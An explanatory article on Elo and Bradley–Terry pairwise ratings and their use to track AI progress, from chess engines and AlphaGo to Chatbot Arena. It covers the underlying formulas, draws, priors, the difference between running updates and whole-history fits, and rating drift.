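# Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings as measures of AI progress over time

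## What pairwise ratings are and how they came to measure machines

A pairwise rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from the player's results against other players. After many contests, a calculation gives each player the number that best accounts for the wins, losses and draws. The players may be people, chess programs or chatbots, and the contest may be a game with fixed rules or a vote on which of two answers is better. The two best-known forms are the Elo rating, which comes from chess, and the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from statistics. Enthusiasts and researchers have rated machines this way since the 1980s, and they often plot the best machine's rating against the year as a record of progress in AI.

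In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Suppose Anna beats Ben two games for every one she loses to him, and Ben beats Clara three to one. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit these results, so the model predicts that Anna would beat Clara six to one, although the two have never played each other. With more players, the results rarely fit exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make all the results most probable. Elo ratings put the same information on a logarithmic scale, so that equal ratios of strength become equal differences in points, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. Anna is about 120 points above Ben and Ben is about 191 above Clara, so Anna is about 311 above Clara.

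### From judgments to chess players

Pairwise ratings began in psychology, where researchers had long asked people to lift two weights and name the heavier, or to look at two grey papers or two lines and name the darker or the longer. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone turned such answers into a scale in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He explained the law more plainly in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*: it relates the distance between two stimuli in the observer's mind to the chance that the observer tells them apart correctly on a single occasion. The calculation uses only the proportions of the answers, so the quality being judged need not have a physical measure. Thurstone applied the law to the excellence of specimens in an educational scale and to opinions on disputed public issues. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later described this independence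 from physical measurement as perhaps the law's main characteristic. It also makes the method usable for something like the quality of a chatbot's answer, which no instrument can measure.

At about the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised a way to rate players in a chess tournament, using what statisticians now call the Bradley–Terry model. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), work on paired comparisons hardly advanced between the two discoveries. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the model's uses now range from sport and psychology to training AI systems on human preferences.

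The United States Chess Federation wanted a fairer rating system than the one it had, and in 1960 it adopted one designed by Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. The world federation, FIDE, followed at the start of the 1970s, and Elo (1978) later gave the system a book-length treatment in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*. The gap between two players' ratings determines the share of points the stronger player should score, which could be looked up in a printed table. A player who does better than expected gains rating points, and one who does worse loses them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the basis of Elo's system. That is true of the mathematics now in general use, but less so of the history. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan records in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the American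 federation first used the bell curve and only later switched to the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model implies.

### Chess and Go programs

Builders of chess machines wanted to beat the best humans but had few chances to try. Regan says they took an interest in ratings because they needed to forecast how strong a machine was on the human scale. The scale also gave them a target. In 1968 David Levy, a strong amateur who became an International Master, bet that no computer would defeat him in a match within ten years. A machine then had to reach his FIDE rating of 2380 to meet him on equal terms.

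Hobbyists in Sweden kept the longest-running record of machine strength. The Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* page traces the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), founded in 1984, to a 1979 forerunner. Its first rating list appeared in the computer-chess magazine *PLY*. Members played the machines against each other at home, normally in 20-game matches at the tournament speed of 40 moves in two hours. In an FAQ from about 1995, SSDF explained that it accepted results only from members and took no tests from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. By the end of 1994, its 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) drew on 162,991 games by 435 computers and reported the first program above 3600 points, a version of the neural-network program Lc0 at 3610. The association stopped publishing at the end of that year.

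A rating list's pool is the set of players whose results against each other determine its ratings. According to SSDF, computers that play only other computers get relative ratings, which are valid only among those computers. To relate its ratings to anything outside the pool, a list needs an anchor, which is a player or set of players whose rating the list-keepers hold at a chosen value so that the other ratings are set relative to it. SSDF used human players as its anchor and set the level of its list from several hundred games that computers had played against people in serious tournaments. That level still reflected Swedish ratings, which SSDF estimated were about 150 points lower than American ones, so the same machine's rating would have depended on which country's players it had met.

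Later lists used different rules. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL, began in the mid-2000s as another volunteer effort, and *The latest CCRL update (22nd November 2025)* (Banks, 2025) shows that its testers are still active. An entry on the Swedish list was a program on a particular machine, such as Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium, so a faster processor raised the rating. CCRL instead adjusts thinking time to each tester's hardware, to match 40 moves in 15 minutes on a reference processor. This removes much of the effect of faster computers, so the ratings mainly reflect the software, although engines that can use several processors still keep that advantage. CCRL also generally tests stable versions, replaces the engines' own opening books with general ones, and forbids learning during rated games.

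These last rules make each entry a frozen model, meaning a system whose version does not change. A grandmaster's rating can fall because the grandmaster is getting older, but a 1995 chess program still plays exactly as it did in 1995 if someone runs it on the same machine with the same settings. If its rating changes, the cause must be the opponents, the number of games, or the calculation. Frozen models are therefore the closest thing a rating list has to a fixed standard.

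Developers of Go programs also used Elo ratings in the 2010s. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported them for successive versions of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5185. The volunteers of Leela Zero, an open project built on the same method as AlphaGo Zero, also used ratings to track their program's training. Comparing 5185 with 2882, the highest chess rating of the world champion Magnus Carlsen, doesn't show whether AlphaGo Zero was further ahead of its rivals than Carlsen was of his, because the ratings come from different games and different pools of players, and no game results link the pools.

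### Chatbots

Chess has rules that determine who wins, but conversation does not. When a group of researchers called LMSYS opened the website Chatbot Arena in April 2023, they let visitors decide the winner. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained in the launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena*, that the problems people bring to chatbots can be open-ended, and that it is very hard to write a program to grade the answers.

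The unit of measurement is the battle, a blind comparison of two answers. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for the better reply. Someone who cannot decide may keep chatting, or may choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the site, justifies using pairs rather than marks out of ten on the ground that many different people will not share one grading standard. Each of them can still say which of two answers they prefer, and Thurstone had much the same situation in mind.

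Chatbot Arena's first list covered nine models and rested on about 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B, a small open model that LMSYS had trained itself, led with 1169 points, and StableLM came last with 858. At first the site updated its ratings after each vote, as Elo does. At the end of 2023, LMSYS announced that it was switching to the Bradley–Terry model, fitted to the whole history of votes at once. This method assumes that each model's strength stays constant, which holds for a model whose weights anyone can download. But a company can alter a model that it hosts itself without telling anyone, so LMSYS began to list dated versions separately where it could. OpenAI's GPT-4, previously a single entry, was split into a March 2023 version at 1201 and a June version at 1152. LMSYS could not say at the time whether the model had become worse or the voters and opponents had changed.

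The site shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. It also ranks systems that make images, video and software, although its newer ranking of AI agents uses signals from their behaviour as well as votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On 22 November 2026 the main text list of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527. Vicuna-13B had fallen from first place to 393rd, and StableLM was still last. The original nine models were in the same order, except that Alpaca and OpenAssistant had swapped places. This is evidence that the method is stable, though not as strong as it could be, because a fit to the whole history probably still relies on many of the same early votes.

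### Why people use ratings to track progress

Most tests of AI systems are fixed sets of questions with known answers, so they have a maximum score, and they stop being useful for comparing systems once several come close to it. A rating has no maximum, so a new system that beats the old leader more often than it loses gets a higher number, and the same list can in principle run for decades. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 for sudden leaps. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of progress at the earlier pace, and none equal to more than ten. No single exam could have covered those 34 years, because a test hard enough for the programs of 2018 would have given those of 1984 a score of zero. The points may not keep their meaning as players approach perfect play.

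A rating also needs no answer key. This is useful because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, a definitive right answer to many complex tasks is hard to establish and sometimes does not exist. Fixed questions can also leak into models' training data, whereas visitors to Arena keep bringing new ones. But unlike checkmate, a vote records one person's preference, so a wrong answer can win if it is more pleasant than the correct one.

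Pairwise ratings are also practical because they don't require every model to face every other. The 427 models on Arena's list form 90,951 possible pairs, too many to test each one thoroughly. As with Anna and Clara, the rating method estimates the missing comparisons from results against common opponents. Zheng and colleagues wanted a ranking system that could place a new model after relatively few trials and handle many models when collecting data on every pair isn't feasible. Researchers studying progress can therefore estimate the rating gap between a 2026 chatbot and a 2023 one even if the two never competed directly.

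### What kind of number a rating is

Ratings form an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero was set at the freezing point of water for convenience. In Fahrenheit, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68, so the second number is no longer double the first.

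Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions, since they depend only on the rating gap, the difference between two ratings on the same list. Chiang and colleagues can therefore fix one model's value at zero and measure the others from there. This also makes percentages of a rating meaningless. A rise from 1100 to 1500 is a gain of 36 percent, but with 1,000 points added to every rating, the same rise runs from 2100 to 2500, a gain of 19 percent. The familiar range of numbers comes from American club chess. Elo aimed to put the median of players keen enough to join the federation at 1500, and took 200 points as his standard deviation, as lecture notes from the University at Buffalo explain. The size of a point is therefore a convention too.

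The comparison with temperature fails in one respect that matters a good deal for any graph covering several years. Water freezes at the same temperature in every decade, so one can check an old thermometer against a new one. A rating list has no such fixed point, because it rates players only against one another. Suppose the best system on a list is rated 1100 in one year and the best system some years later is rated 1500. Taken at face value, the 400-point gap means that the later system would beat the earlier one ten times for every loss. But the two may never have met, and in the meantime other players have filled the pool, the judges and their questions may have changed, and the list-keepers may have revised the calculation. It is therefore unclear what the gap measures.

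## Turning a rating gap into a win probability

Anyone can convert a rating gap into an expected score, which is the average result per game, counting a win as 1, a draw or tie as one half and a loss as 0. If draws are impossible, the expected score is simply the probability of winning. Because 400 Elo points stand for a factor of ten in the Bradley–Terry odds, a player A who leads B by D points has odds of 10^(D/400) to one. Since odds of x to one are the same as a probability of x/(1 + x), A's expected score is

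E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Running the calculation backwards gives the gap that corresponds to a known score:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

| Rating gap | Odds | Expected score | Expected score on Elo's bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| 35 | 1.22 to 1 | 55.0% | 54.9% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 92.1% |
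| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The last column uses Elo's original bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points for each player. The two curves give almost the same probabilities for gaps up to 200 points and differ only at large gaps.

When players are closely matched, every seven rating points adds about one percentage point to the stronger player's expected score. A 10-point lead is hard to notice because it raises the expected score over 100 games from 50 to less than 51.5. According to Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, playing with the white pieces is equivalent to a lead of about 35 points. The curve flattens at larger gaps, so increasing the lead from 400 to 800 points raises the expected score only from 91 to 99 percent.

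When rating gaps are added, the corresponding odds are multiplied. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 points above C, then A is 400 points above C, and A's odds against C are 3.16 × 3.16, or ten to one. Expected scores can't be added or multiplied this way. If A's expected score against B is 76 percent and B's against C is also 76 percent, A's against C is 91 percent. The estimate for Anna and Clara assumed that the players' odds multiply, which may be false.

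### Base 10 and base e

Statisticians usually write the Bradley–Terry model with natural exponentials, so that a difference of θ in strength gives odds of e^θ. Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. Kargi and Salinas (2026) scale their ratings this way in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* and then add 1500. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, points out that the multiplier changes neither the fitted probabilities nor the order of the models.

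Mixing the two units in one formula produces wrong probabilities. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the well-known paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, gives the win probability as a natural exponential with the constant 1/400. By that formula, a 200-point lead gives a win probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62 percent. But a figure caption in the same paper gives 75 percent, which fits base 10. With a natural exponential, the constant should have been about 1/174. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) repeats the formula.

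The published ratings are probably unaffected, because DeepMind computed them with BayesElo, a program whose documentation uses base 10 (Coulom, *Bayesian Elo Rating*). But readers who copy the printed formula will wrongly conclude that a 400-point lead means odds of 2.7 to one.

### How precise a gap is

A gap calculated from a limited number of games has a margin of error. If A's true winning chance is p and there are no draws, A's score over n games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in the score moves the gap by 174/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

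standard error of the gap ≈ 174 / √(n p (1 − p))

After 1,000 games, the standard error of the estimated rating gap is 11 points if the players are equal, but 55 points if one of them scores 99 percent. In the lopsided match, the estimate depends almost entirely on the ten or so games that the stronger player loses. Quadrupling the number of games halves the error. It takes about 4,800 games for a true 10-point lead to be two standard errors above zero.

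When training AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the current best network with a new version only if the new one won more than 55 percent of 400 games, to avoid choosing on noise alone. A 55 percent score corresponds to a 35-point Elo lead, and the standard error for 400 games between equally strong networks is about 17 points. A new version that was no better than the old one would therefore have passed only about one time in forty.

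When two players are compared only through a third, the errors combine. If the A–B and B–C gaps are each based on 1,000 even games, the standard error of the gap between A and C is about 16 points. The formula also assumes that every game is an independent trial with the same odds, which is optimistic for chatbots. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that the variance of Arena votes up to August 2024 was 1.71 times what it would be under a simple model of independent votes. The usual correction would widen the standard errors by about 31 percent. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the factor was 1.13.

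AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program, by 89 games to 11. Those odds correspond to a gap of 363 points, with a standard error of about 55. The published ratings were 5185 and 4858, a gap of 327, which predicts about 87 wins. The 36-point difference between the two gaps is smaller than the standard error. Even a larger difference would be hard to interpret, since the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match gave each program two hours. The result does support treating the natural exponential as a misprint, because with it a 327-point gap predicts only 69 wins, more than four standard errors below the actual 89.

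### Draws

Many chess games and chatbot votes have no winner. The Elo formula counts a draw as half a win, so it predicts the average score but not the number of draws. An expected score of 75 percent could mean 75 wins and 25 losses in 100 games, or 50 wins and 50 draws.

In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 chess games against the engine Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Counting each draw as half a point, it scored 64 percent, which corresponds to a rating lead of 100 points. Without the draws, the result is 28–0, and no finite rating gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes 28 straight wins more probable.

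Draws also make the 100-point figure more precise than the formula above suggests. Its standard error is about 17 points, compared with the 36 that the formula gives for a 64 percent score over 100 games, because a draw is close to the average result and so a match with many draws varies less. The figure also combines games played with both colours. AlphaZero scored 75 percent with White and 53 percent with Black, which correspond to gaps of 191 and 21 points.

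Silver and colleagues also started 100 games from each of 12 popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24. The rating gap is 78 points if each draw counts as half a win, and 433 if draws are dropped.

Neither method predicts how often two players will draw. Statisticians have two standard models that do, and both add a tie parameter, ν, to the strengths a and b of the players. In the Rao–Kupper model, published in 1967, a tie occurs whenever the two performances differ by less than a threshold:

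P(A wins) = a / (a + νb), P(B wins) = b / (νa + b)

The remaining probability goes to ties. Davidson's model, from 1970, instead gives ties a weight of their own:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab)), P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models both make ties most likely between equal players. In Davidson's model the ratio of wins to losses is still a/b, so a 400-point gap means ten wins for every loss, however many draws there are. Davidson's model gives a gap of 433 points when fitted to the 1,200 games ignoring colour, the same as dropping the draws, and the Rao–Kupper model gives 239.

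All these numbers describe the same games correctly. They differ because a rating point means something different in each model, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing how the list's maintainers treated draws. BayesElo uses the Rao–Kupper form, with an extra term for White's advantage. It then rescales the ratings so that small gaps match the ordinary formula, because early users complained that its numbers looked unfamiliar.

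How ties are counted also affects chatbot ratings. Kargi and Salinas follow Chatbot Arena's convention and count a tie as half a win for each side, while *What Wins a Vote?* uses only battles with a winner. Suppose one model gets 40 votes, its rival gets 20, and 40 visitors choose a tie. The rating gap is 70 points by the first method and 120 by the second.

A single tie parameter is also too simple. Berg found that people of equal rating drew between 35 and 55 percent of their games, and engines between 46 and 84 percent, with more draws at higher ratings. BayesElo's default draw setting, 97.3 points, implies that equal players draw about 27 percent of the time, if one ignores White's advantage. Szots and Modern Times (2024), in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, discuss the setting of 194 points that BayesElo estimates from CCRL's full database of games at 40 moves in 15 minutes. That setting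 implies a draw rate of about 51 percent.

On Arena, some pairs of chatbots tie more often than others. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fitted both models to 1.37 million comparisons, of which 20.4 percent were ties, and found errors above 10 percent in the predicted ties. Letting the tie parameter vary from pair to pair cut those errors by a factor of about a hundred. The highest-ranked chatbots kept their places under every model tested, while the lower ranks changed more.

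### Results with no losses

A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. As with AlphaZero's 28 wins, the best-fitting gap is infinite. To get a finite gap, a rating program needs a prior, an assumption about the ratings that is independent of the results. A simple prior adds imaginary draws between the players. One imaginary draw changes the score to 100.5–0.5 and gives a gap of about 921 points. Two draws give a gap of about 802 points.

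Kargi and Salinas instead subtract a small penalty for strengths far from zero. For a 100–0 match between two players, their formula gives a gap of about 1,256 points. The games are the same in every case, so the range of more than 400 points comes entirely from the prior.

The match does set a lower limit on the gap. If the true gap were 607 points, AlphaGo Zero would win all 100 games about one time in twenty, and a smaller gap would make a clean sweep even less likely. We can therefore be fairly confident that the gap was larger than about 600 points, but the match puts no upper limit on it. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had a published lead of 1,446 points over AlphaGo Lee, which predicts about one loss in 4,100 games. No match of ordinary length could test that prediction, so a lead this large has to be estimated from results against programs of intermediate strength.

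Priors have even more influence on short matches. Coulom compares BayesElo with an older program, EloStat, which puts the winner 600 points ahead whether the score is 1–0 or 10–0. BayesElo's prior favours ratings that lie close together, so BayesElo puts the winner 82 points ahead after 1–0 and 338 after 10–0. This is more sensible because one win is weak evidence, but the prior also tends to rate a new program with few games too close to its opponents.

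### How well the curve fits real results

The mathematics doesn't guarantee that real players follow the curve. Berg tested it on 2.1 million games played since 1990 between people rated at least 2000. The largest error came from ignoring White's advantage. The weaker player also did somewhat better than the formula predicts. In Berg's fitted model, a 2400-rated player with White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872, should score like a player rated 2573. Berg warns that the estimate may be less accurate at such extremes.

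Uncertain ratings would produce this pattern even if the curve were exactly right. Suppose a list shows a gap of 200 points, but the true gap is equally likely to be 100 or 300. The favourite's expected score is then the average of 64.0 and 84.9 percent, which is 74.5 percent, instead of the 76.0 percent the curve gives for 200 points.

Berg found the opposite among engines. In nearly 100,000 CCRL games between programs rated above 2900, favourites did better than predicted. An engine rated 3400 playing White against one rated 3200 performed as if it were rated 119 points higher, with White's advantage accounting for about 39 of those points.

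The cause may be the rating software, since CCRL uses BayesElo. In *ELOStat, Ordo, and Bayeselo*, Hair tested several rating programs by treating the 400 in the formula as unknown and estimating it from the results. With BayesElo's default settings, CCRL's list of faster games gave about 361, so engines 100 points apart scored as if they were 111 apart. The rescaling described above explained the difference from 400. After Hair switched it off and estimated the draw rate and White's advantage from the games, the figure was 400.

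Using Ordo, a program that applies the ordinary formula, Hair got an estimate of 399 from the same games after allowing for White's advantage. He got 400 from IPON, a list of fairly evenly matched engines. These results are good evidence for the logistic curve at moderate gaps, although Hair tested the ratings on the same games he used to compute them. The fit was worse for ChessWar, a series of tournaments between engines of widely varying strength, where the estimate was 377. ChessWar's engines also had few opponents in common, so it is unclear whether the curve or the thin data caused the worse fit.

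The shape of the curve matters most for large gaps, where evidence is scarcest. At 800 points, the logistic curve predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in 100 games, while Elo's bell curve predicts about one point in 430 games. A rating list may reach an 800-point gap by adding up many small, well-measured gaps, but predicting the result of a direct match from the total still depends on which curve is right.

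For chatbots, Bakshi and colleagues tested the rule that rating gaps add, using 1.8 million Arena votes. They selected pairs of models that had met each other and at least three of the same opponents, then compared each pair's direct result with the one implied by the shared opponents, both in log-odds. If gaps add, the direct log-odds should rise one for one with the implied log-odds. For models from different companies the slope was 0.99, so the rule holds very well on average.

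Rating gaps understate the stronger model's win probability when the two models are closely related. With ties dropped, votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings imply, and votes between two sizes of the same generation were 1.26 times as decisive. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 untied battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, while results against other models implied 60.3 percent. The direct gap was 105 rating points, and the implied gap was 73. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare two similar answers on the few details that differ, so a small improvement is easier to see. Counting ties as half a win, as Arena's own ratings do, lowers the figure for two versions of one model from 1.37 to 1.19.

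## How ratings are computed, and when the computation itself moves them

Ratings are computed in one of two ways. The older method adjusts two players' ratings after each game and then discards the result, so it can be done by hand. The newer one keeps every result and finds the ratings that best fit all of them together. Both use the same curve for the expected score, but they can give quite different ratings to a player whose strength hasn't changed.

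### The game-by-game update

Elo's update compares a player's actual score in a game, S, with the expected score, E, that follows from the rating gap. It multiplies the difference by a constant called K and adds the result to the old rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

If both players have the same K, the opponent loses as many points as the player gains. With K = 32, a common choice, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal opponent and about 29 for beating someone rated 400 points higher.

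Suppose Anna wins two of three games against Ben, and Ben wins three of four against Clara. All three start at 1500. If Anna's games come first, her opening win takes her to 1516 and Ben to 1484. She is now the favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so a second win adds only 14.5 points. When she loses the third game, she drops 18.8 points. Ben then beats Clara three times and loses their last game. The first row of the table shows the final ratings. The second row shows them for the same results, but with the games between Ben and Clara played first.

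| Method | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update, Anna–Ben games first | 1511.7 | 1513.9 | 1474.4 |
| Update, Ben–Clara games first | 1514.7 | 1509.1 | 1476.2 |
| Bradley–Terry fit, any order | 1643.9 | 1523.5 | 1332.6 |

Whether Ben finishes ahead of Anna depends on the order of the games, because each update uses the ratings at that moment and the effect of older results shrinks. With K = 32 and steady, evenly matched opponents, a result loses half its effect after about 15 more games. This is useful for players whose strength changes, but for a frozen model it loses good evidence. A frozen model's rating also never settles. Against equal, correctly rated opponents, it varies around the right value with a standard deviation of about 53 points at K = 32, or 30 at K = 10.

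*Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) derives a statistical meaning for K from the Bradley–Terry model. If the old rating is an estimate with variance σ², the best new rating is roughly the old one plus σ² × (ln 10/400) × (S − E). Setting K = 32 therefore amounts to assuming that the old rating has a standard deviation of about 75 points. The formula is approximate because the exact version uses the expected score at the new rating, while Elo uses the expected score at the old rating and so always overshoots.

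The overshoot hardly matters in a weekend tournament, but programs can play hundreds of games in one batch. In Wise's example, a player rated 1250 scores 65 percent against opponents also rated 1250, which implies a true rating of about 1358. With K at 116, processing 400 games in a single batch gives a rating of 8210, while the exact formula gives 1356.

### Fitting all results at once

A Bradley–Terry fit starts with guessed ratings and compares each player's actual total score with the total predicted from those ratings. If Anna, Ben and Clara are all rated 1500, Anna should have 1.5 points from her three games, Ben 3.5 from seven and Clara 2 from four. They actually have 2, 4 and 1. The program therefore raises Anna's and Ben's ratings, lowers Clara's, recalculates the predicted totals, and repeats until they match the real ones. They match at strengths of 6, 3 and 1, where Anna's predicted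 total, for example, is 3 × 2/3 = 2.

The ratings that make each player's expected total score equal the actual total are also the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Raising a player's rating slightly changes the logarithm of the probability of all the results in proportion to the player's actual score minus the expected score. Elo's S − E is this difference for a single game. After each game, the running update moves the ratings one step in the direction that makes that game's result more probable, while the fit keeps adjusting the ratings until all the results together are as probable as possible.

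The fit uses only who played whom, how often, and with what score, so the order of the games cannot affect the ratings. It also spreads the players over 311 points, compared with about 40 for the running update. The running update starts all three players at the same rating and moves them less than 32 points per game, so seven games are too few to bring them to their proper distances.

A fit can, however, change the rating of someone who has not played. Suppose Anna and Clara play for the first time and Clara wins. The running update leaves Ben's rating unchanged, but the fit moves him from 120 points behind Anna to 18 points ahead of her. This is because the result is evidence that Anna is weaker than she seemed and Clara stronger, and Ben has beaten Clara three times out of four. On a list with millions of votes, a single result has almost no effect, but many together can shift the rating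 of a model that nobody has used for months.

### How points leave a pool

When both players have the same K, a game only transfers points between them, so the pool's total changes only when someone enters or leaves. This makes the running update prone to drift.

A newcomer who enters at 1000 but plays at the level of 1500 takes points from opponents correctly rated at 1500. The newcomer's predicted score is 0.053 per game but the actual average is 0.5, so with K = 32 the newcomer at first gains 32 × 0.447, or about 14 points per game, and the opponents lose the same amount. The transfer shrinks as the newcomer's rating climbs. In a pool of the newcomer and nine such opponents, it stops when all ten are rated 1450. The gaps between their ratings are then correct, but the nine opponents have each lost 50 points without playing any worse, so a graph of their ratings over time would wrongly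 suggest that they had declined.

A player who enters with the right rating and then improves has the same effect, but more slowly. Someone who joins at 1200 and retires at 1700 brings 1200 points into the pool and takes 1700 out. If ten such members of a 100-player club retire and ten new players join at 1200, the club's average rating falls by 50 points, even if its standard of play stays the same. Players who enter too high, or who decline before they leave, add points to the pool.

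Federations can offset the loss by giving players different values of K. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers and most players under 18, 20 for most others, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. An underrated junior then gains twice as many points as an adult opponent loses, so the game adds points to the pool.

### Inflation and deflation among human players

Top human chess ratings rose for decades, with the 100 best players averaging about 2550 from 1975 to 1985 and 2703 in July 2012. One possible source of inflation was FIDE's old minimum rating of 2200. People whose real strength was just below it appeared on the list only while they were overrated, and then lost their surplus points to others. But the best players may instead have improved. The moves themselves are better evidence than a list of results, which cannot separate the two explanations. Regan and Guy Haworth used a chess engine to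 judge the moves in FIDE tournaments and found little or no inflation between 1976 and 2009.

Lower down the list, the problem was deflation, or downward drift. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a study for FIDE, Sonas (2024) examined five years of games and found that players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68 percent instead of the expected 76. A 68 percent score corresponds to a gap of only 131 points. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were about 60 percent of the published rating differences.

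Sonas mainly blames the formula for a player's first rating, which spread newcomers out too widely. Newcomers who started low soon took points from established players, while those who started high soon lost points to them. From 2010 to 2013 these gains and losses roughly cancelled, because 46 percent of new ratings fell between 1600 and 1899. After 2015 the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, so established players lost far more points to newcomers than they gained. Every January from 2010 on, the list had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or more, although huge numbers of young players had joined at lower ratings and had years to improve.

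In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan said that rating gaps below 2000 were overstated, but that games between two players above 2000 were relatively free of the problem. That fits the fairly small errors Berg found among players rated at least 2000. Entry ratings may not be the only cause. Random error in ratings also makes favourites underperform, and FIDE made ratings noisier in 2014 by raising K from 15 to 20 for most adults. But noise spreads ratings in both directions, so it would not by itself lower the whole list.

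FIDE acted on most of Sonas's proposals. It added 0.40 × (2000 − rating) to each rating below 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. This shrank every gap in that range to 60 percent of its old size, as Sonas's estimate implied. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, and it now includes two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents when it calculates a first rating. The changes took effect on 1 March 2024 (FIDE, *New rating regulations come into force*, 2024). About 350,000 people got a new rating that day (TarjeiJS, *FIDE Adjusts Ratings For 350,000 Players In Major Change*). Their rating histories show a jump of up to 400 points that doesn't reflect any change in how well they play.

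In simulations of the games of 2022 and 2023, the adjustment removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall. According to TarjeiJS, the Norwegian arbiter Otto Milvang objected that it would reset the deflation without stopping it, because talented juniors would still climb at the expense of established players. The blogger vladchess, in *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025. This is weak evidence for Milvang's objection, because some 3,500 new players joined each month, and on a list of roughly 450,000, newcomers rated about 130 points below the average would produce the same fall even if nobody's rating drifted.

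Games between countries are more informative. *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, a post by Ghita that also advertises his book, analyses nearly 200,000 such games from 2025. Vietnamese players performed as if their ratings were 101 points too low, and Swiss players as if theirs were 64 points too high. One official list can evidently contain several pools of players whose ratings drift apart. More than 80 percent of rated games in 2025 were between players from the same country, which left few results to correct these differences.

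Special rules can also move points from weak players to strong ones. Under the 2024 rules, FIDE treats any gap above 400 points as 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92 percent. With K = 10, a grandmaster therefore gains 0.8 points for beating a beginner, whereas the uncapped formula would give almost nothing. The beginner, who has a higher K, loses more than the grandmaster gains. Chess.com's article *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* describes a dispute over a grandmaster who had played many blitz games against much weaker opponents but denied doing it for the points. FIDE had by then stopped rating rapid and blitz games with a gap of 600 points or more if either player was above 2600.

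### Whether a stronger newcomer lowers an unchanged model's rating

People who follow engine and chatbot lists often disagree about this, and the answer depends on the calculation.

Under the running update, a newcomer lowers the old model's rating only if the newcomer's starting rating is below its true level. A strong newcomer that starts with the right rating scores what the formula expects, so on average it takes no points from anyone. If it starts too high, the old model's rating rises. The newcomer can affect the old model's rating without playing it, because a player that loses points to an underrated newcomer becomes underrated itself and will take points from its next opponent.

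When a fit holds the pool's mean rating fixed, every newcomer above the mean lowers everyone else's rating. Suppose Dora joins Anna, Ben and Clara after their first seven games and beats Anna ten times for every loss, which puts her 400 points above Anna. If the average of the four is held at 1500, the other three each drop by 136 points, and Anna falls from 1644 to 1508. The gaps between the three stay the same. On a list of 427 models, one newcomer 400 points above the mean lowers the others by less than a point each, but a hundred such newcomers lower them by 76 points. The rating of a model that doesn't change will therefore fall year after year as the field improves.

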